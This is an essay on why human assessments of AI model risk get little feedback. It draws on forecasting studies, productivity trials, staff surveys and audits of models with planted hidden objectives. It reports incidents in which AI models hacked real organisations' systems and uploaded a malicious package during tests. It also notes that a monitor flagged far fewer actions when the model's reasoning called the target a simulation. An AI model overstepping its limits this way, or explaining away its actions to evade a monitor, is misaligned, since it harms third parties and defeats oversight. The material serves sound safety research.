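A claim that a model lacks a dangerous tendency is the hardest to check. One transcript can be enough to establish that a model has such a tendency. In a transcript that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems install it. If an assessor wrongly claims that a model would never do such a thing, the claim can still look correct to them for a long time, because the right circumstances haven't come up or because nobody noticed when they did.

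### How precautions remove the test

Acting on a warning makes feedback even scarcer, because a restricted model can't do the harm the reviewer feared. That harm can follow only when a company releases a dangerous model without restrictions, and even then somebody has to notice the harm and connect it to the model.

Anthropic's products include classifiers, separate programs that scan a conversation and stop it if it looks like hacking. Anthropic tried three sets of classifiers on the records of three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Every set reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), before the instructions ended. If Anthropic didn't switch the classifiers off when it measures hacking ability, they would have stopped each session at that point, and it wouldn't have learned what the models did next.

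Anthropic believes the same misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. It says its safeguards would provide further protection if the misbehaviour did occur. The safeguards are sensible protection for the public, but because of them, ordinary use may provide little evidence about whether Anthropic's belief is true.

A company can recover some of the evidence by counting what its safeguards block. Anthropic also tested the filter that vetoes individual actions in its coding product. The filter would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a refusal. Counting such refusals would expose a reckless model fairly quickly. But a low count doesn't mean that a model is safe. The filter would have refused only 7% of an internal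 research model's actions, possibly because its attack looked so much like a normal exercise.

Assessors can also observe some outcomes when a model is withheld from general release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. This supports Anthropic's judgement that the model was very good at hacking, though other models and extra attention to security may have contributed to the rise. Assessors can't tell from this count how much damage criminals would have done with the model, which was the risk that led Anthropic to withhold it.

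### How long discovery takes

When something does go wrong, the developer may take months to find out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into other organisations' systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | By September 10 |
| Three other Claude models break into three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | July 24 | July 27 (two of the organisations), July 30 (public) |
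| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |

The portal holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, drawing on documents that an Australian minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened, after a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency 29 days later, and the agency's staff saw the message the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from June 18, a day earlier than Information Age, presumably because of the time difference. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

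According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Australian government systems had not detected the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar delay. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to start searching 141,006 of its own test runs two days later, and by the following day it had found three similar incidents. The earliest was from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before anyone looked. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

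That search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering records for METR. Epoch AI's records date the release of Claude Opus 4.6 to February 5, so the evidence already existed at release, about six months before anyone at Anthropic recognised it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe in any of its models. Those tests had never included a hacking exercise that looked partly real and partly simulated and had no intended solution within its limits.

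Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the four incidents already known and nothing else as bad. This is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were probably also easier to find than average, since earlier searches had found them.

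One of Anthropic's automatic monitoring programs would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning. A company that relies on a monitor like this would get the least feedback about the models that are best at explaining away their behaviour.

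Even after assessors learn of an incident, they may find it hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of an exercise. By September 10, it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and it regretted making such strong claims based on what the models had said.

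The July report also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic cautiously called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But when Anthropic later reran that model from earlier points in the attack, it carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. This is the kind of equivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein had in mind, because the report was accurate but someone who saw only the original run would have learned the wrong lesson from it.

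### How few models there are to learn from

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus up to June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks. Some of them beat the previous leader by less than the index's margin of error, so fewer than 17 may be really new cases.

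Someone who had studied every one of these leading models would have had 17 chances to judge a new one as a whole. A weather forecaster gets that many chances in under three weeks. The learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected averaged 103 rounds, and at this pace it would take about 14 years for 103 leading models to appear. Hardly anyone could use all the leading models before release, because competing companies make them.

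The median lead is also slightly shorter than the time OpenAI may have taken to find the breach in Australia. An assessor may already be working on a model's successor by the time she learns how her judgement of that model turned out.

This shortage mainly affects judgements about whole models. An engineer can check hundreds of individual answers from a single model, and some of what she learns will carry over to the next model.

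### What a clean record is worth

An official who has cleared ten models of some danger, and has never yet proved wrong, might seem to have an excellent record. To see how much it is worth, let p be the chance that any one of her clearances is wrong. If the chance is the same each time and the cases are independent, the probability that all ten are right is (1 − p)¹⁰. The upper bound on p, at the usual 95% level, is the value that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

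(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

This gives an upper bound on p of about 26%. An official who is wrong about one model in ten would still clear ten in a row without a failure 35% of the time, so this record isn't enough to tell her apart reliably from someone who is never wrong. She would need 59 clearances without a failure to bring the bound down to 5%. At Epoch's rate of 17 leading models in about 28 months, that would take roughly eight years.

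The calculation so far assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only half, the chance that a clearance visibly fails is p/2, so the equation becomes (1 − p/2)¹⁰ = 0.05 and the bound on p doubles to 52%.

| Models cleared, with no failure seen | Upper bound if people notice every failure | Upper bound if people notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 17 | 16% | 32% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% |

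If people would notice fewer than about a quarter of the failures, ten clean results set no limit on how often an official is wrong, because even one who was wrong every time would have more than a 5% chance of hearing about none of the ten errors.

Real clearances don't fit the assumptions very well, and each mismatch tends to make a clean record less informative than the table suggests. Models become more capable, so an official who was right about the last five may be more likely to be wrong about the next. The cases aren't independent if one clearance relies on another, as Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 relied partly on its earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5. Recent clearances have also had less time to fail.

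Officials' true error rate could be close to zero, and the bound does not estimate it. A wrong clearance need not lead to disaster, because a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody uses. Officials also usually have test scores and outside reviews to support their decisions. The calculation covers only the extra trust an official has earned by being right before, which is small after ten models.

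### What happens when people score predictions about AI

Assessors could learn more quickly from predictions that can be checked on a known date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict events, has collected predictions about AI since 2022. Its results so far suggest that even well-informed people tend to underestimate AI progress.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of the kind Tetlock identified. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. On AI, however, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*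 reports that participants underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports similar results from 2026. Members of a regular panel predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute concluded from recent results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

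The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked for forecasts of METR's time horizons, measured by the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey began. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The median forecasts for when a model would reach eight hours were 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively. These questions are easy to score once the date arrives, because each has a number, a date and an outside organisation that publishes the answer. But METR's difficulty with Sol's cheating suggests that the answer could depend heavily on a marking rule.

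Forecasters have sometimes done well. Epoch AI compared median forecasts for 2025 with actual results on five benchmarks. They were about right on two, RE-Bench (AI research tasks) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), and fairly close on two others, OSWorld (using a computer) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software). On Cybench, the hacking test that Mythos Preview later solved completely, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

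Epoch's analysis of the written explanations suggests that some respondents relied on a feeling that Cybench was hard instead of extending its existing trend. This is only the analyst's guess, based on a few dozen people, but it is the part of the study most relevant to impressions. Epoch also revised one of the study's answers, the final OSWorld score, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing the comparison, which is a small problem for the study.

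These results apply only partly to hands-on judgements. The forecasters were predicting the scores of models they couldn't try, and many presumably reasoned deliberately. An assessor can try the model, which should make her task easier. The questions about AI also aren't independent tests of skill, because a single surprise, such as faster progress in general, can make many forecasts wrong at once.

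Still, the forecasts show that people who know a lot about AI can err in the same direction, and the Institute could find this error only because it had recorded the forecasts in advance. These studies don't show whether the people who clear new models underestimate them in the same way, but if they do, they will make the more dangerous kind of mistake.

### How an assessor could keep score

A company could ask its assessors to write down predictions before release, each with a probability, a date and a rule for deciding the answer. It could then use the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, defines as the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

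Brier score = (1/n) · Σ(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the assessor gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of predictions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, without exaggerating or hedging.

In this invented example, two assessors make the same four predictions about a new model. The numbers in brackets are the squared errors.

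| Prediction | Outcome | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1,000 internal jobs include a false report of finished work | Yes | 80% (0.04) | 95% (0.0025) |
| Coders prefer it to the old model in a two-week blind trial | Yes | 70% (0.09) | 95% (0.0025) |
| At least half the engineers with access still use it daily after 60 days | No | 60% (0.36) | 95% (0.9025) |
| Outside testers report, within 90 days, a dangerous ability that the company had ruled out | No | 5% (0.0025) | 1% (0.0001) |
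| **Brier score** | | **0.123** | **0.227** |

Both assessors favored the correct outcome on three of the four questions, and B's predictions were closer on those three. But B was very confident and wrong on the third question, so B's overall score was only slightly better than if B had said 50% every time. Four predictions are far too few to show which assessor is better. With a few hundred, the company could see whether events that B calls 95% likely happen 95% of the time.

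The last row shows why even this method works poorly for rule-out judgements. Suppose 5% of clearances are wrong and people notice every failure. An assessor who always gives a 5% chance of failure will get an average score of 0.0475, while one who says failure is impossible will get 0.05. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take a very large number of models. If nobody notices the failures, both assessors will get nearly perfect scores, and the overconfident one will do slightly better.

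An assessor should therefore predict things that somebody will observe, such as how often outside testers will get past a safeguard, or how many harmful actions the company's filters will block in the first month. She can also make conditional predictions, for example about what will happen if the company releases the model without a particular restriction, and cancel them if the company keeps the restriction. Cancelling them keeps her from getting credit for a harm that the company prevented, but she doesn't learn whether she was right.

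A good record would also separate the four kinds of judgement. Assessors would write down their predictions before seeing the test scores or hearing from colleagues. The company should then compare these predictions with those of a simple rule, such as extending the trend on an index. If an assessor's predictions are no more accurate than the rule's, her impressions add little to it, at least on questions the rule can answer.

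Twenty predictions about each of Epoch's 17 leading models would have produced 340 results, which is a much better basis for learning than 17. The results wouldn't be independent, because an assessor who misjudges a model will probably get several predictions about it wrong.

Both companies have started to publish more of the outcomes that such a record would need. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for reporting what it learns about its models' behaviour, beyond what appears in system cards, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment on September 16, along with six reports. The breach in Australia, which OpenAI had known about since August, didn't appear to be among them, because incidents that affect third parties go on what the company calls its "Slow Track". Incident reports let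 an assessor compare her earlier impressions with what happened. To score those impressions, she would also need the probabilities she and her colleagues wrote down before release, including those for problems that never appeared.

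## Controlled experiments comparing impressions with measured results

Researchers can run experiments without waiting for companies to keep such records. They can ask people for a judgement, write it down and measure the answer themselves. They have tested judgements of how much a model helps with work, which questions it will answer correctly, which research ideas will succeed, and what is wrong with a deliberately altered model.

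### METR's trial of early 2025

An engineer who says that a model makes her faster is comparing how long her work took with her estimate of how long it would have taken without the model. METR ran a randomised trial to measure that difference. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 developers worked on large public software projects that they had known for five years on average.

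Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. Because the developers had defined the jobs before the toss, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into three. With AI allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and a job took two hours on average.

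| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on the time a job took |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before each job | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', even though the experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn at least $50 for an accurate forecast.

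The slowdown finding is now dated. It concerned models from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not hold for newer models, smaller projects or unfamiliar code. The more lasting result is that the developers misjudged the direction of the effect even after using the tools for hours on their own work.

The developers were fairly good at predicting how long a job would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual time when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. This looks like fractionated expertise. A developer has had years of feedback on how long jobs take, because she finds out each time she finishes one, but hardly any on how long a job would have taken under other conditions.

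### Why using the tool didn't correct the belief

Nobody sees the same job done both with and without AI. For example, a developer who fixes a bug with AI in 90 minutes can't then fix it for the first time without AI.

The participants had better information than most engineers do. Each did about eight or nine jobs with AI allowed and seven without, and they reported the times themselves. But a developer can't reliably detect a modest effect from so few jobs. If about two thirds of jobs take between half and twice as long as she forecast, comparing eight jobs with seven will give her an estimate of AI's effect that is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. On the same assumption, she would need about 240 jobs to have even a 50% chance of detecting a 19% slowdown, which is nearly as many as the 246 that all 16 developers did together.

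A developer can't tell from her own times whether AI made her faster, so she may unknowingly answer an easier question, such as how hard the work felt. METR labelled 84 hours of usable screen recordings and found that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Judging speed by effort would be attribute substitution, but this explanation is only a guess, and Becker and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were trading speed for ease.

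Developers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In that trial, freelance developers wrote a simple web server, and those with Copilot were 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%.

The measured effects in these two trials were 75 percentage points apart, but the average beliefs were only 15 points apart. The people, tasks and tools all differed, and two trials can't establish a pattern. Still, the figures are what one would expect if people believed they had gained a moderate benefit regardless of the tool's actual effect. If so, an official who surveyed them would get nearly the same answer about a tool that slowed them down as about one that sped them up a great deal.

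### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and called them an unreliable signal.

| Group | Effect of allowing AI on time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
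| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR reports the result for the returning developers as "a speedup of -18%". The minus sign means less time, so these developers were faster with AI. Their estimate therefore changed from a slowdown in the first trial to a speedup in the second, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes it as "essentially unchanged". Both confidence intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped.

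METR distrusts the data mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

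METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. That is plausible, but the argument relies partly on developers' sense of which tasks AI speeds up most. The first trial gave reason to be careful with such judgments, because developers were wrong about the average effect. They may still be able to tell a task where AI saves days from one where it saves nothing.

The trial also shows that if people find a model too useful to give up, nobody can measure what they would have done without it. This is a practical problem for an AI company that wants to check its staff's impressions, because its staff are probably among the people least willing to work without the model.

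### Later evidence on the gap

In May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had measured both belief and outcome in the same people with the same measure in real work. Other recent evidence is less direct.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review from November, found that studies of AI coding assistants report gains most consistently when they rely on developers' own sense of their productivity. Studies with objective measures include many more neutral and negative results. The two kinds of study covered different people and tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much developers misjudged their productivity. The review also found that developers often criticised the tools even where most measures of their output improved, which counts against the idea that users are enthusiastic about everything.

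Part of the gap may arise because one developer's use of AI makes more work for others. *Vibe Coding* describes records from the company Faros AI covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The review is mistaken about METR's trial, so its summaries of other work need checking too. If this one is right, a developer may correctly feel faster while her colleagues lose time to her code, and her impression would then be a poor guide to whether AI is speeding up the company.

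Knowing about the gap may help people correct for it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the first trial and adjusted their answers. They may have adjusted too far, or AI may help less with their work. If METR's explanation is right, its staff corrected an overall estimate, the same kind of belief that feedback changed among Kahneman's army assessors.

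METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Predicting which questions a model will answer

People who have seen a model do one task usually have to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions on subjects from law to arithmetic.

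For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the changes followed consistent patterns, and the researchers could train a small language model to predict them fairly well. The model predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time.

The researchers used these predictions to estimate how well people's expectations would fit eight models. They scored each expectation as

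score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the probability of a correct answer that the person expected, and α is how much wrong answers count relative to correct ones. If α is 1, they count equally. If α is 99, the score suits someone who would use the model only when at least 99% sure that it was right. The researchers then rescaled the results to between 0 and 1.

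| Model | Equal weight (α = 1) | Wrong answers count 99 times as much (α = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident in the largest models where mistakes have serious consequences. However, the differences in the right-hand column are tiny and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order of the models there is weak evidence. The overall size of the scores is more informative. In that column, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people would have given it a little over a 60% chance of getting them right. This was true of both weak and strong models.

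In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions three players held after they swapped places in a football match. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identically worded problem, but the model failed. Their confidence would have been reasonable if a person had given the answers.

The participants were members of the public who judged unnamed models from a single answer, and those models are now very old. A researcher who has used language models for years should expect such uneven ability, but she still has to learn where it occurs from the models themselves rather than from what she knows about people.

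### Predicting which research ideas will work

AI researchers have far more relevant experience than the public, and Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested them on their own subject in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The team took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for making a model reason better, and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks, according to the papers. For each of five topics, five researchers judged between 6 and 12 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. Two thirds of the researchers had published on their topic.

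The majority of each group chose the better idea in 48.9% of the 45 pairs, which is no better than chance. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 63%, so modest skill is still possible.

The paper also gives two figures that make the experts look better than this, but both need to be compared with chance. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Each person's vote counts towards the majority, though, so five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. The other figure is 60.0%, the combined score of the best researcher on each of the five topics, but these researchers were chosen using the same questions. If five people tossed coins for nine questions, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average, so the 60.0% doesn't show that some of the experts were good.

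Wen and colleagues have evidence that such results can be predicted, even though the experts failed to do so. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known outcomes, and its accuracy on 1,585 later pairs rose from about 52% to 77%. On the experts' 45 pairs, which were harder than average, it scored 64.4% with the help of a program that searched for related papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models.

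In terms of the lens model, the environment contains usable cues, but the experts hadn't learned to weigh them. For example, the paper suggests that they often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one. Their normal work probably doesn't correct this, because a researcher learns how her own idea turned out but seldom tries the rival she rejected, and she never gets the results of 6,000 comparisons in a row.

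This matters for judging AI models because Anthropic's staff reported weak research taste as one of Claude Mythos Preview's shortcomings. A researcher has good grounds for dismissing a model's idea after the experiment has failed, but if she dismisses it after only reading it, she is relying on the skill that Wen and colleagues couldn't detect. Their experts judged written summaries of other people's ideas, however, and someone who knows the project may do better.

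### Studies that treat expert preference as the right answer

Wen and colleagues could mark their experts wrong because each pair had a measured result. Many studies have no such result and use experts' preferences instead. For example, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a test from Anthropic researchers, examines whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model gets a point if it prefers the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

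Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, because partners' scores were no longer independent after their discussion.

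| Which preferences the researchers compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |

These researchers' first impressions agreed at a rate close to the 50% expected from two people choosing at random between two proposals. Discussion didn't help overall. It seems to have helped when people felt sure afterwards, but there were only 65 such comparisons.

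The final test keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence about both. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's choices 77% of the time, and they call this the accuracy of human experts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with safety researchers' judgments. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, and Baig and colleagues say that such work often has no ground truth. If most safety researchers overrate a fashionable technique, a model that overrates it too will score higher than one that recognises its flaws.

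Filtering for agreement is reasonable if the experts' errors are mostly accidental. Some were, since in 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but not an error that everyone shares, because no disagreement reveals it. Another 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Experiments could settle those and give researchers feedback that discussion can't provide.

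### Models with planted flaws

Known-answer tests provide a right answer for judgements that normally lack one. Organisers train a model to have a hidden tendency, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published an exercise of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model secretly aimed to exploit the system that rewarded it, and they had trained it not to admit this. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, three of four human teams found the aim. This is encouraging, but with four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. In a later exercise by another group, access to models' inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough for auditors to pick out the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

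Human exercises are hard to repeat, because people who have heard the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They planted 14 tendencies, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each tendency in two ways and used two methods to train the copies not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent could use up to 25,000 tokens per audit and make ten guesses at the end, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

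| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from a helper program | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model writes in the user's place, with prompts from a helper program | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words are already written, with prompts from a helper program | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
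| Chat, plus a technique that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools were useful only when a helper program wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, its success rate was about the same as with chat alone. In two thirds of the audits where the agent could have given the model raw text to continue, it never did. The honesty technique did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to spend its time on false leads.

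Chatting worked well for finding tendencies that show up in ordinary answers. With chat alone, the agent reliably noticed flattery and self-promotion, and it identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. Chatting worked badly when the tendency appeared only in special circumstances. For example, one model criticised AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the tendency in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 15 of 16 with the better tools.

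A different model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. An Anthropic employee trying the model under her own name might also miss it. Seeing only praise, with no normal answer to compare it with, she might conclude that the model was pleasant or that her work was good.

Even useful evidence didn't always lead to the right conclusion. One model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The reports from the other auditor described this growing enthusiasm directly, but the agent took it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that thinking of the right hypothesis is hard, though checking one is easy. A person who had seen several peppy models might have recognised the fault at once, as Klein's fire commanders recognised familiar situations. The experiment couldn't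 test this because its auditor was a fairly small AI model, not an experienced person.

### Whether such exercises could train intuition

Known-answer tests could give assessors much of the practice that ordinary work doesn't. An assessor can learn which flaws she found and which she missed as soon as the audit ends. At two exercises a week, she could examine 56 models in about half a year. It would take far longer for that many frontier models to be released.

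Neither exercise tested whether people improve with practice, so this is a prediction from the theory. Because people in the lens-model experiments learned little from outcomes alone, the organisers should also show the assessor which early replies showed signs of the flaw.

Practice sets would also need to include sound models. Every model in AuditBench has a planted tendency, so an auditor who always says that something is wrong is always right. In real assessments serious flaws may be rare, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose an assessor flags 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If half the practice models are flawed, 89% of her flags will be correct. If one real model in 20 is flawed, only about 30% will be. Practice could therefore make her quite skilled but also teach her to trust her suspicions too often.

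Assessors might also learn to recognise how a tendency was planted. Some of the models in AuditBench had learned their tendency from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models given the milder training against confession, averaged across all the tools. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of conversation-trained models given the tougher training, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points there. Hogarth would call practice on only the easier models a wicked environment, because assessors would get prompt, clear feedback and become confident in methods that fail on the harder ones.

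Nobody knows which kind is closer to a natural flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues think their flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because such narrow training changes a small part of the model, while a flaw that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Claude Mythos 5's recklessness, for example, was a natural flaw, and the worst of it appeared in a kind of hacking test that Anthropic hadn't tried before release.

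The organisers can reduce these problems by holding back some tendencies and training methods until a final test. If an assessor does better than a novice on kinds of flaws she has never practised on, she has learned something general. A company could also have new employees examine the pre-release versions of old models whose faults were discovered months later, as long as the employees haven't heard about those faults. These faults would have arisen naturally, but a company has only a few of them, and they would all be faults that somebody eventually noticed.

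## Surveys of laboratory staff about new models

An AI company can also ask many of its staff the same question about a new model and count the answers. Anthropic has done this for several models, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it based a decision about catastrophic risk mainly on the answers of 16 people. Such a survey still counts impressions, even though a count looks more like a measurement than one official's impression does. It is therefore useful only if staff are good at judging what the company asked them.

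### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old version, a model crossed the threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic could no longer rule this out with automated tests, because the model had scored above the cutoffs on most of them. Anthropic explains in the system card that it relied primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff.

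Anthropic asked staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months of better tools and scaffolding (also called a harness) would turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher in their own area of work.

| Answer | People who first gave it |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Five of the 16 had given a worrying answer, but several of them had also said things that didn't fit with it. For example, they doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or reported gaining very little from the model. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either thought of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It published the result as 0 of 16.

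Inconsistent answers are a good reason to check, but Anthropic checked only the answers that pointed towards danger, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the 11 who said "unlikely" had been thinking of a harder threshold than the one Anthropic meant, their answers would have stayed in the count because nobody asked them. If one conversation was enough to change the reading of all five worrying answers, the question was probably unclear or people's views were not firmly held, and either problem would affect the other 11 answers too.

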